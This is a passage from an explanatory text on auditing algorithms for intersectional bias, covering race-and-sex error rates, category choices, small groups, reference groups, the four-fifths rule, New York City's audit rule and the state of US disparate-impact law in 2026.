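The comparison by race is more useful, since 20% against 10% would worry most auditors. But the 20% combines different rates for Black men (15%) and Black women (30%), so a bank that wanted to fix the problem could not tell from this comparison that the rate is higher for Black women.

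Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, found a similar pattern in a model that predicts whether American law students will pass the bar exam. Passing is the positive label, so a false negative is someone who passed although the model predicted failure. By sex alone, the false negative rate was 0.63% for women and 1.74% for men. By race alone, it was 1.02% for white candidates and 2.58% for all others. Combining the attributes gave eight rates:

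| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| **Asian** | 0.24% | 1.95% |
| **Black** | 3.87% | 6.53% |
| **Hispanic** | 0.72% | 2.68% |
| **White** | 0.38% | 1.49% |

Women have a lower rate than men in every racial group, so the comparison by sex shows the correct direction, but it hides how much the rate varies by race among women. The model's rate for Black women is ten times its rate for white women and 2.6 times its rate for white men. The category "nonwhite" hides even more, because it averages the group with the highest rate, Black men, with the group with the lowest, Asian women.

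Ghosh and colleagues summarise the eight rates by dividing the lowest by the highest, which gives about 0.04, where 1 would mean equality. This ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the number of errors. They don't publish the group counts, but the lowest rate, 0.002398 for Asian women, is what a single error among 417 people would give. If so, one more error would have doubled the ratio, and one fewer would have made it zero. The high rates for Black candidates are better evidence of a problem than the ratio. Publishing the numerator and denominator next to each rate, as in the loan table, lets readers check how much a ratio depends on a few errors.

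### Categories for race and sex

The categories determine which gaps an audit can find. New York City requires employers that use software to screen job applicants to have it audited for bias every year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires auditors to report selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together. The rule takes its categories from a federal form on which employers report the makeup of their workforce. Hispanic or Latino people form one category, and everyone else is counted as white, Black, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Native American or Alaska Native, or two or more races. Combining these seven categories with two sexes gives 14 groups.

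Under this scheme, a woman who is both Black and Hispanic counts only as Hispanic. Other organisations record race and Hispanic ethnicity as two separate answers, including Boston Children's Hospital, whose emergency department is studied in Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*. Of its 4,383 visits by Black patients, 463 were by patients who were also Hispanic, and the New York scheme would move all 463 out of the Black category. But asking separate questions can make the error rate for "Other" hard to interpret. "Other" was the largest racial category at the hospital, with 38% of visits, about two-thirds of them by Hispanic patients.

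People of mixed race fit badly into any such list. New York's categories put them all in one group, so a person with Black and white parents is counted with a person with Asian and Native American parents. An analyst could instead count each person in every group that person names, but then the groups overlap and their counts no longer add up to the total. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which puts each person in exactly one group, can't represent partial membership.

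The city's tables list only male and female, so they have no row for anyone who reports another gender. This group may include many people even if it is a tiny share of the data. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records on 3.4 million job applicants, of whom 0.07%, or more than 2,000 people, gave their gender as "other".

When categories don't overlap, the counts for the combined groups should add up to the single-attribute totals, which is easy to check. In New York's worked example, the Hispanic counts don't add up. The table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the software selected 204 (50%). The table by race and sex lists 205 Hispanic men, with 90 selected, and 190 Hispanic women, with 82 selected, for a total of 172 out of 395 (43.5%). People of unknown sex can't explain the difference, because the table by race has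 13 more applicants but 32 more selections. The other six racial categories and the totals by sex add up exactly, so the error is probably in the Hispanic row of the table by race. Correcting it would lower the Hispanic selection rate from 0.97 of the white rate to 0.84.

### Self-reported, observed and inferred attributes

Most of these studies rely on self-reports, which show how people identify. This may differ from how others see them. An observer's classification, like the skin types in Gender Shades, may be better for testing whether a loan officer's decisions or a camera's performance depend on people's appearance.

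Analysts who have neither kind of data sometimes infer race from names and addresses. Even a fairly accurate method can badly distort the figures for a small group, because a small share of a large group can be many people relative to the small one. Suppose a method labels 5% of the bank's white women as Black and gets everyone else right. Of the 480 creditworthy white women, 24 are then counted with the 50 creditworthy Black women and make up about a third of the combined group. If the bank refused 10% of those 24, as it did white women in general, the measured false negative rate for "Black women" is (15 + 2.4) / 74 = 23.5%. The gap with white women shrinks from 20 points to 13.5, although the bank's decisions have not changed.

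Inferring race can also exaggerate a gap. If the method relies on addresses and so does the bank's scoring formula, the mislabelled white women may be the ones the bank refuses most often. If the bank refused half of them, the measured rate would be 36.5%. Errors in inferred race therefore do not always make an estimate conservative. An analyst who can obtain self-reports for even a sample of the applicants can check how often the method is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often for people the bank refused.

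### Missing answers

Some people leave questions about race blank, and some organisations never ask. If the blanks have nothing to do with the decisions, leaving these people out makes the groups smaller but doesn't systematically raise or lower the rates. If they are related, the rates can change a lot. Suppose 5 of the 50 creditworthy Black women in the loan example gave no race. If the bank had refused all five, the false negative rate for the remaining 45 would be 10 / 45 = 22%. If it had approved all five, the rate would be 15 / 45 = 33%.

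New York City requires the auditor to leave out people whose race or sex is unknown and to report how many there are. The city's example has 250 such people and 2,571 with known attributes. The city does not require a selection rate for the people left out, although calculating one takes no extra data. If the software selected 47% of the people with known attributes and 25% of the others, readers would have reason to doubt that the two sets of people are alike.

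Another option is to merge missing answers with a real category. At the children's hospital, Lett and colleagues counted patients as "Other" if they chose that category, declined to answer, could not answer or had an unknown race. They describe the same step for a second hospital, which treats adults, but its published counts have no "Other" row, and the five named groups account for all 160,016 visits. The patients of unknown race therefore seem to be missing from the analysis, and a reader can't tell how many there were. Keeping "unknown" as a separate row would be clearer, even though it isn't a social group.

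### Merging, dropping or keeping small groups

Rates for small groups are unreliable, so analysts often leave these groups out or combine them with others. Ghosh and colleagues criticise both practices. They argue that leaving groups out hides discrimination against sparse populations, such as indigenous people. They also argue that a general "protected" category can hide differences among the groups inside it, although their own table by race uses such a category.

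The merged rate depends on which groups the analyst combines. In the loan example, combining Black women with Black men gives a false negative rate of 20%, while combining them with white women gives 11.9%. An analyst who has to merge groups should therefore decide which ones to combine before seeing the rates, and keep the separate counts in an appendix.

Under New York City's rule, an auditor may leave a group that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with the highest one. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate. Three of the 14 groups in the city's example are small enough to omit. One is Native American women, who have the lowest selection rate in the table, 7 of 17 or 41.2%. Their impact ratio of 0.789 is the only one below the four-fifths threshold, so omitting them would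 remove the table's only warning. But if the software had selected one more of these women, their ratio would have been 0.90.

A percentage threshold doesn't fit the problem very well, because the reliability of a rate depends mainly on the number of people in the group. In the city's second example, four of the 168 applicants are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. They make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to calculate their ratio. With 100,000 applicants, the same rule would let the auditor omit a group of 1,900. A minimum count would avoid both results. Whatever the threshold, it seems best to exclude groups only from the comparisons and still publish every group's counts, unless they are so small that they would reveal what happened to an identifiable person.

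### Each rate has its own denominator

A group can be large enough for one rate and too small for another. The loan table has 100 Black women, so one decision changes their positive decision rate by 1 percentage point. But only 50 of them would repay, so one wrongful refusal changes their false negative rate by 2 points. As the base rate moves away from 50%, one error rate is computed from fewer people and the other from more. If only 10 of the 100 would repay, each wrongful refusal would change the false negative rate by 10 points, while the false positive rate would be computed from 90 people. Readers therefore can't judge how reliable the error rates are from a single "group size" column.

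The adult hospital provides a real case. The true label there is admission to a ward, and the counts from Lett and colleagues differ greatly between groups:

| Group | Emergency visits | Admitted | Not admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American Indian or Alaska Native women** | 257 | 70 | 187 |
| **American Indian or Alaska Native men** | 170 | 82 | 88 |
| **Black women** | 27,486 | 3,124 | 24,362 |
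| **White women** | 50,174 | 18,147 | 32,027 |

American Indian and Alaska Native women made more visits than the men but had fewer admissions. The women's positive decision rate and false positive rate are therefore more reliable than the men's, but their false negative rate is less reliable. The researchers set aside half of the data to test their models, so the test set includes about 35 admitted women. Each one the model misses adds almost 3 percentage points to the women's false negative rate.

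The denominator also affects how much a pooled rate can hide. Black women made 30% of women's visits but only 13% of women's admissions, so they count more than twice as much in women's positive decision rate as in women's false negative rate. If a model did badly with Black women, the false negative rate for women as a whole would barely show it.

Analysts also need to decide whether to count every decision or each person once, for example by using only the first visit. The hospital's 160,016 visits came from 90,005 patients, so a few people with many visits can dominate the rate for a small group. The two methods measure different things, and both are reasonable, but analysts have to state which one they used. Formulas for sampling noise that treat every case as independent will overstate the precision of a rate based on repeated visits.

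### Correcting for race and sex separately or together

If pooled rates hide how combined groups are treated, a correction aimed at pooled groups might miss the same people. Lett and colleagues tested this with models that predict, soon after a patient arrives in an emergency department, whether the patient will be admitted, so that the search for a bed can begin early. A false negative is a patient the model did not flag who turns out to need a bed.

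The correction gives some patients more weight than others during training. A search procedure tries many sets of weights to find models with a low false negative rate in the worst-off group and good balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The search includes balanced accuracy because a model could otherwise reach a false negative rate of zero by flagging everybody. In the version that treats the attributes separately, a patient's weight is the sum of a term for race and a term for sex. The version for combined groups adds a term for each combination, so Asian men, for instance, can receive a weight that differs from the sum of the weights for "Asian" and "male".

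The researchers split the data at random into two halves 100 times. Each time they trained every version on cases from one half and tested it on the other. For the adult hospital they cut the training data further, to about 10% of the total, to save computing time. At the adult hospital, the mean false negative rate across the groups defined by race and sex was

- 14.2% without any correction,
- 13.2% after correcting for race and sex separately,
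- 12.5% after correcting for their combinations.

The separate corrections produced more than half of the improvement, and correcting for race alone helped more than correcting for sex alone. At the children's hospital, correcting for combinations lowered the mean from 10.8% to 10.2%.

The changes for individual groups were small. Moving from separate to combined corrections lowered the false negative rate from 20.5% to 19.2% for Asian men, from 15.0% to 14.4% for Asian women and from 16.1% to 15.3% for white women. The gap between Asian men and white women fell only from 4.4 points to 3.9. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the combined correction reduces missed admissions than that it makes the groups more equal. Lett and colleagues chose to improve the worst rate rather than equalise rates, because a model can also equalise rates by getting worse for the groups it serves well.

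It is less clear whether other errors increased. The corrected models ranked admitted patients above discharged ones about as well as before, scoring 0.84 or 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But this score doesn't depend on the hospital's threshold for flagging a patient, so we can't tell from it whether the corrected models also flagged more patients who went home.

Results for the smallest groups can rest on very few patients. The researchers say they considered only groups with at least 0.1% of visits (160 visits at the adult hospital and 22 at the children's hospital). Yet they report a statistically significant improvement, from 13.4% to 10.3%, for non-Hispanic American Indian or Alaska Native boys at the children's hospital. This group had only 19 visits, which is below the minimum, and 10 admissions, so each test used about five admitted patients. The result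 was fairly stable when the split was repeated 100 times, but every split used the same ten admissions, so the repetition doesn't show whether the result would hold for other patients.

### Which decisions to pool

Analysts also group decisions, often without noticing. If an employer fills a hundred kinds of job, the analyst has to decide whether to compute the selection rate for Black women across all the jobs together or for each one separately.

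Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants by their performance in online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then either recommended each applicant or did not. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. They don't show how well the applicants would have done the work, so the study can compare positive decision rates but not error rates.

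With all positions pooled, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 0.90 times the rate for white applicants, well above the four-fifths threshold. Earlier research by the company had also pooled its data and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

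The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact where a group's rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests. The software had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of 772 positions (10.62%) and on Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.32%). The denominators are smaller than 1,746 because the researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. The affected positions were popular and received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants.

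Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the contrast with a hypothetical example of software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave a similar example in an interview with Smith (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, and said the study had found roughly this. The published counts fit this explanation only loosely. If strong effects in opposite directions were common, many positions should show an adverse impact on white applicants, but only 4 of 877 did. Dilution could produce much of the contrast without any cancelling. If a quarter of Black applications went to positions where the ratio was 0.70 and the rest to positions where it was 0.97, the overall ratio would be about 0.90.

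Pooling jobs can also create a gap that exists in no single job. Suppose the software accepts 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of race. If three-quarters of white applicants but only a quarter of Black applicants apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the pooled acceptance rates are 65% and 35%. The software accepted both groups at the same rate within each job, though the reason for the pooled gap may deserve attention.

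The study's main analysis concerns race alone, but an appendix combines race with gender. It reports an adverse impact on Black women in 8.48% of the positions tested, Black men in 9.67%, Asian women in 6.70% and Asian men in 5.23%. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the disparities follow race regardless of gender. But a larger share of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on them, 43.84% compared with 35.43% for Black men. Both shares are higher than the 25.87% for Black applicants as a whole, partly because the test compares each combined group with the highest of eight rates rather than the highest of four.

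About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, often because employers decide whether the company may collect it. The researchers did not infer the missing data and had no names to infer it from. They expect their results to understate the problem, since complete data would add affected applicants and allow tests of more positions. This is a good argument about the number of affected positions, which could only grow if the existing results held up. The percentage of positions affected could rise or fall, because nobody knows whether the untested positions are better or worse than the tested ones.

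Denominators are also easy to mix up when reporting the study's results. Stanford HAI says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with an adverse impact on their group, but in the study 26% is the share of applications. The share of applicants who applied to at least one such position is 30.70%.

New York's rule allows an audit to combine data from several employers, and its main worked example does so without separating the jobs. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the software. In one of the city's examples, an employment agency has six months of data, too little for a statistically significant audit, so it may rely on an audit of other employers' data if it contributes its own. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, but fewer than half of their positions had enough data to test for Black applicants,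 and the percentages in the appendix imply that only about 660 did for Black women.

A sensible compromise is to pool decisions only if the same rule made them about people who wanted the same thing. Positions that share a model are natural candidates, and the study's 1,746 positions used only 555 models. If the pooled groups are still too small, the analyst can calculate the gap within each position and average the gaps, which prevents differences in who applies where from distorting the result. For Black applicants, the study's ratio is 0.84 when averaged over positions and 0.90 when calculated from the pooled rates. The average can still hide a few bad positions among many good ones, so the analyst also needs to report the separate results. The invented bank applies one rule to one kind of loan, so its 2,100 decisions belong in one table, but they would need two tables if half were about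 mortgages and half about credit cards.

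## Choosing the reference group

The bank in the loan example refuses 30% of creditworthy Black women. To measure a gap, an analyst has to subtract another rate from this one, and several choices are reasonable. Depending on the choice, the gap ranges from 13.75 to 20 percentage points.

### The options

An analyst can name a reference group before looking at the data. American studies often use white men because they are assumed to have faced the least discrimination. The analyst can also choose the largest group, whose rate is based on the most cases and so varies least by chance. A third option is whichever group does best in the data. This requires no assumption about who is privileged, and it compares everyone with a result the system already achieves for some people.

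Other references combine several groups. The pooled rate covers everybody, including the group under study. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe it as the typical choice in research on algorithmic fairness, which often counts a system as fair if

|m(G) − m(·)| < ε for every group G,

where m(G) is the group's rate, m(·) is the rate for the whole data set and ε is a small tolerance. Leaving the group itself out of the pool gives the rate for everyone else. This suits the plain question of whether Black women fare differently from other applicants. The unweighted mean averages the group rates, so 100 Black women count as much as 1,000 white men.

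An analyst can also compare every pair of groups, which removes the need for a reference group. Four groups make 6 pairs, and the 14 groups in a New York City audit make 91. Some researchers require the ratio between any two groups' rates to lie between e^−ε and e^ε. Checking the groups with the highest and lowest rates is enough, because they are always the most unequal pair. For the bank's approvals, that pair is white men and Black women. Their ratio is 62 / 40 = 1.55, so ε would have to be at least ln 1.55 = 0.44 to meet the requirement. The four-fifths threshold corresponds to an ε of 0.22.

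The table applies these options to two of the bank's rates. The last row compares each group with people of the same race and the other sex.

| Reference | Its FNR | FNR gap of Black women | Its PDR | Impact ratio of Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White men** | 10% | 20 points | 62% | 0.806 |
| **White women** | 10% | 20 points | 60% | 0.833 |
| **Everyone pooled** | 11.2% | 18.8 points | 59.0% | 0.847 |
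| **Everyone outside the group** | 10.4% | 19.6 points | 60.0% | 0.833 |
| **Unweighted mean of the four groups** | 16.25% | 13.75 points | 53% | 0.943 |
| **Same race, other sex** | 15% | 15 points | 40% | 1.25 |

White men are the usual fixed reference. Here they are also the largest group and have the highest approval rate, so all three options select the same reference group. The options differ in the COMPAS figures from Gursoy and Kakadiaris, where Black men are the largest group and have the highest rate of wrongful higher-risk ratings, 33.1%. If the largest group were the reference, Black men would have a gap of zero by definition, and every other group would appear to have an advantage.

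The gap between Black women and white men compares groups that differ in both race and sex. Comparing Black women with white women holds sex constant, and comparing them with Black men holds race constant. In the loan example, these gaps are 20 and 15 points, respectively. An analyst who wants to know whether the bank treats Black women worse than white women needs the 20-point gap, whichever reference group the main table uses.

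If all the groups share one reference, changing it moves every gap by the same amount. Black women's false negative rate stays 15 points above Black men's whether the analyst measures both from white men or from the pooled rate. A reader who has all the group rates can therefore convert the gaps from one reference to another. The gaps don't all move by the same amount when each group is compared with everyone outside it, because each group then has its own reference. Black women's rate is 19.6 points above everyone else's and Black men's is 4.1 points above, a difference of 15.5 points instead of 15.

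### How the choice can mislead

A large group dominates the pooled rate. If w is the group's share of the cases in the denominator, then

gap from the pooled rate = (1 − w) × gap from everyone else.

Black women make up only 4.1% of the bank's creditworthy applicants, so their gap is similar whether it is measured from the pooled rate (18.8 points) or from everyone else's rate (19.6 points). But suppose Black women make up 90% of the qualified applicants for a care job, and the software rejects 30% of them and 10% of everyone else. The pooled rejection rate is then 28%. Black women's rate is 20 points above everyone else's but only 2 points above the pooled rate, because they make up most of the pool.

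The pooled rate also depends on who is in the data. As a badly treated group's share of the data grows, the pooled rate moves towards the group's own rate and its gap shrinks, even if the system treats everyone as before. If the auditor multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population, as Kearns and colleagues do, the weighted gap grows instead. Himmelreich and colleagues give the example of a model that is right about 15% of a group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007. If the auditor collects more data and the group's share reaches 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 (misprinted as 0.014 in their text), although the model is no worse. This could discourage auditors from collecting more data on the group.

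An unweighted mean keeps large groups from dominating, but it still includes the group being studied. Black women's 30% has a quarter of the weight in the mean, so their gap is 13.75 points instead of the 18.3 points it would be from the mean of the other three groups.

A fixed reference group can hide groups that do better than it. In the bar-exam model that Ghosh and colleagues examined, the false negative rate was 1.49% for white men but below 0.8% for Asian, white and Hispanic women. The rate for Black women was 2.4 percentage points higher than for white men and 3.6 points higher than for Asian women. An audit that used white men as the reference and listed only the groups doing worse would leave out Asian, white and Hispanic women.

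COMPAS shows the same problem. Among people who were not charged with another violent offence, the tool gave Black women a higher-risk rating 7.3 percentage points more often than white men, but 10.3 points more often than white women. It rates men as riskier than women of the same race, so comparing Black women with white men hides part of the racial gap among women. In hiring, white applicants don't always have the highest selection rate. Across the pymetrics positions that Bommasani and colleagues tested for white applicants, their selection rate averaged 96.2% of the highest group's rate.

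The best-off group can also change from one rate to another. In Fairlearn's toy data set of 18 cases, group a has the highest positive decision rate (75%), but group b has the lowest false negative rate (40%). A report that compares every rate with that of "the best-off group" may switch reference groups between columns, which readers could easily miss. For the false positive rate, the best-off group depends on whether approval counts as a benefit to people who would not repay. If it does, the bank's white men are best off; otherwise Black women are, although they have the highest false negative rate.

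Choosing the group with the best measured rate as the reference exaggerates gaps when that group is small, because a small group can have the best measured rate by chance. Suppose a bank's true approval rate is 60% for every group. Three groups are so large that their measured rates are almost exactly 60%, but the fourth has only 20 applicants. About four times in ten, the small group's measured rate is above 60% and it becomes the reference. Over many audits, the reference rate averages 64.3%, which creates a false gap of more than 4 points for the large groups. In about one audit in twenty, the bank approves at least 16 of the 20, and all three large groups fall below the four-fifths threshold.

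The ratio of 0.962 for white applicants is also hard to interpret. A ratio to the highest group can't exceed 1, so chance alone makes its average fall below 1, even for a group that every employer treats the same as the others.

An auditor can reduce the problem by requiring a minimum number of cases before a group can serve as the reference. The auditor can also identify the best-off group in one year's data and measure the gaps in the next year's, because a group that came first by luck is unlikely to have the same luck again.

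### White men as the norm

One objection to using white men as the reference group is that it treats their outcomes as normal and everyone else's as deviations. A table of "gaps from white men" has no row for white men, so readers may overlook the possibility that the system is too lenient with them. The bank in the loan example may be too lenient with white men, since it approves 20% of those who would not repay, the highest such rate in the table. Raising the other groups' rates to 20% would close the gap, but the bank would make more loans that end in default.

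The practical argument for a fixed reference is that it keeps results comparable over time. Suppose that next year the bank approves 66% of white women instead of 60%, and nothing else changes. If the reference is the best-off group, Black women's impact ratio falls from 0.645 to 0.606, even though their approval rate is the same. If the reference is white men, the ratio stays at 0.645. A regulator who tracks many banks over many years has good reason to want this stability.

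Fixing the reference group is only a partial solution, because the group's approval rate can still change. If the bank cut its approvals of white men from 62% to 50%, Black men's ratio would rise from 0.806 to 1 even if the bank approved no more Black men. The auditor could prevent this by using a fixed rate, such as the first year's 62%, but would then have to account for any change that affected every group, such as a recession.

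Neither argument requires the reference group to be white men. White women would be just as stable a reference, and they form a large group in the loan data. The objection is partly about presentation, and an auditor can address much of it by publishing the rates of all groups, including the reference group, in one table. The choice of reference still matters for anyone who sets a threshold, because it can determine who passes.

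Health statisticians also have to choose a reference group. Keppel and colleagues, whose report on health disparities used the mammogram example, advise analysts to state the reference point explicitly and generally prefer the most favourable group rate. That works well for health, where a low death rate is good for any group and one group's rate shows what others might achieve. It also works for wrongful refusals, which benefit no group. It is less convincing for approval rates, because the highest rate may reflect careless lending.

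Himmelreich and colleagues propose asking whether the system works well enough for each group instead of comparing groups. An auditor might require the bank to refuse no more than 15% of creditworthy applicants in any group. The bank would meet this standard for white men, white women and Black men, but not for Black women. Unlike a limit on gaps, the bank couldn't meet this standard by treating the other groups worse. But someone has to justify the 15%, and a bank that refused 2% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 14% in another would pass.

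### The four-fifths rule

US employment regulators use the group with the highest selection rate as the reference group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on job discrimination, and other federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must then justify it, usually with a study showing that the procedure predicts job performance.

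EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) tests for adverse impact in four steps: compute each group's selection rate, find the highest, divide the other rates by it, and look for ratios below 0.8. In its example, an employer hires 60% of white, 51% of Black, 48% of Hispanic and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the rate for American Indians indicates adverse impact. If the reference were instead the unweighted mean of the four rates, 51%, the ratio for American Indians would be 45 / 51 = 0.88, and no group's rate would indicate adverse impact.

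The agencies call the rule a rule of thumb, and it has exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still show adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. EEOC's *Questions & Answers* illustrates this with a ban on applicants who have an arrest record. If the ban excludes 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of others, the selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94. The agencies would nevertheless find adverse impact, because the figures come from a large national sample and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be excluded. (Their argument switches from the selection ratio to the rejection ratio, which gives a much larger number here.)

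A ratio below 0.8 may mean little if it is based on few people. In another of the agencies' examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, for rates of 20% and 15% and a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies generally would not act on a difference that a single hire could reverse, unless it persisted over a longer period. One reason they gave for not relying mainly on significance tests is that, in a small sample, such a test often fails to confirm even a large real difference.

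For the statistical part, Bommasani and colleagues use a standard test for two proportions. If s₁ and s₂ are the higher and lower selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of the two groups combined, then

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

and a z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. Comparing the bank's white men with its Black men gives p = 720 / 1,200 = 0.60 and z = 0.12 / 0.038 = 3.2. In a hiring case with these numbers, Black men would pass the four-fifths rule at 0.806, but the difference would be statistically significant, so an agency could still find adverse impact if it judged a gap of 12 points to matter in practice. Bommasani and colleagues would not count this case, because they also require a ratio below 0.8. Their criterion is narrower than the guidelines in this respect.

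Black men's result also shows that the choice of reference can determine whether a ratio close to the threshold passes. If the bank had approved one fewer Black man, the ratio would fail against white men (0.798) but pass against white women (0.825) and the pooled rate (0.839).

The guidelines do not require employers to compare groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women and white men. The EEOC said employers need only compare men with women and racial groups with one another, because neutral procedures without an adverse impact on any race or sex are "unlikely to have an impact against a subgroup". This is a guess, and the earlier example with approval rates of 80% and 20% shows that it can be completely wrong. The agencies did ask employers to keep records that would reveal such an impact, and warned that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination.

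### New York City's rule and the defaults in software

New York City's bias-audit rule, which implements Local Law 144, does require the comparison of combined groups. Like the federal guidelines, it uses the category with the highest selection rate as the reference group. The combined categories are a departure from those guidelines, although DCWP, the city's consumer-protection department, describes the rule's calculations as consistent with them. The rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The rule sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using software with a ratio of 0.6 as long as it publishes the result and meets the law's other requirements.

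The audit's comparisons by sex, by race and by both together each have their own reference group. In the bank's figures, these are the groups with the highest rates: men (60.0%), white applicants (61.1%) and white men (62.0%). Splitting groups can raise the highest rate and lower the lowest, but never the reverse, because a pooled rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, which can't all be below it or all above it. The lowest impact ratio in the combined table therefore can't exceed the lowest in either of the other tables. For the bank, it is 0.645, compared with 0.764 by race and 0.963 by sex. A lower figure in the combined table is partly a result of the finer categories and doesn't by itself show that race and sex interact.

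The option to leave out categories below 2% of the data resembles a federal provision in which the EEOC excused employers from adverse-impact calculations for groups under 2%. However, the EEOC measured that share mainly against the local labour force. A group that is common in the area but rarely applies would still need a calculation under the federal guidelines, while an auditor in New York could omit it. Omitting a tiny category helps when the best-off group is the reference, because it can keep that category from becoming the reference by luck.

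Fairness software has default ways of comparing groups, often without drawing the user's attention to them. Fairlearn's function for demographic parity subtracts the lowest selection rate from the highest, or divides the lowest by the highest, without requiring the user to name a reference group. Its function for equalized odds computes the difference between the highest and lowest true positive rates, does the same for false positive rates, and returns the larger of the two. For the toy data it returns 1.0, the worst possible score, because of the false positive rates of groups a and b, which have three truly negative people between them. Fairlearn's users can compare groups with the overall rate instead.

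Aequitas, an open-source audit toolkit from the University of Chicago, reports the ratio of each group's rate to a reference group's. The user can name the reference group, use the largest group, or use the group with the lowest value of each metric. Using the group with the lowest value makes sense for error rates that harm people, but it can mislead for decisions people want. For the bank's approval rates, this option would make Black women the reference group because the bank approves them least often, and white men would have a ratio of 1.55.

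Many developers apply the four-fifths threshold to such ratios as a general test of fairness. Fairlearn warns that the threshold has no validity outside US employment law, where it is only one kind of initial evidence. A loan model does not meet any legal standard for lending by having a ratio of 0.81, and nobody designed the 0.8 threshold for false negative rates.

### The legal position in late 2026

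The four-fifths rule is based on disparate-impact liability, the idea that an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a group, whatever the employer intended. In 1971, the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, to include this liability. Congress added it to the statute in 1991.

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end the use of disparate-impact liability. The law firm review *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (Seyfarth Shaw, 2026) reports that the order directs the EEOC to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work, including by dismissing lawsuits. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional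 because they pressure employers to make decisions by race to avoid unequal results.

The Office of Legal Counsel accepts in the opinion that group statistics can serve as one piece of evidence of intent, but it interprets Title VII as prohibiting only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Anyone who sues would have to show that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less of one. The office also objects that nearly every hiring practice has some adverse impact on some protected group. This is almost inevitable if the reference is the group with the highest selection rate, because every other group then falls below it. However, the four-fifths threshold and the exception for small numbers exist to filter out minor differences.

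Federal agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for hiring federal employees, removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis gives 31 July as the effective date and expects little practical effect on private employers. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the proposal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but the commission appears not to have issued one by early December. The rescission would not determine how other agencies apply the guidelines.

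The guidelines have thus not been withdrawn, but the federal government no longer supports them. Withdrawing them would not repeal the disparate-impact provision in Title VII, and an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel doesn't bind the courts, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims on their own. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) makes this point to employers. The experts quoted by Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, likewise advise employers not to abandon adverse-impact analysis. An auditor who computes impact ratios against the group with the highest selection rate therefore follows a method that courts know well, whatever the EEOC does next.

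State and local laws are further reasons to keep measuring. Withdrawing the federal guidelines would not repeal Local Law 144, which is a city law. In California, regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems and make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July that state lawmakers were also advancing new transparency and testing requirements.

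The European Union's AI Act classes software for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness as high-risk and requires its providers to examine their data for possible biases. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The act doesn't specify a reference group or a threshold like four-fifths, so providers have to choose a comparison and defend it.

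## Summarising many groups by range and standard deviation

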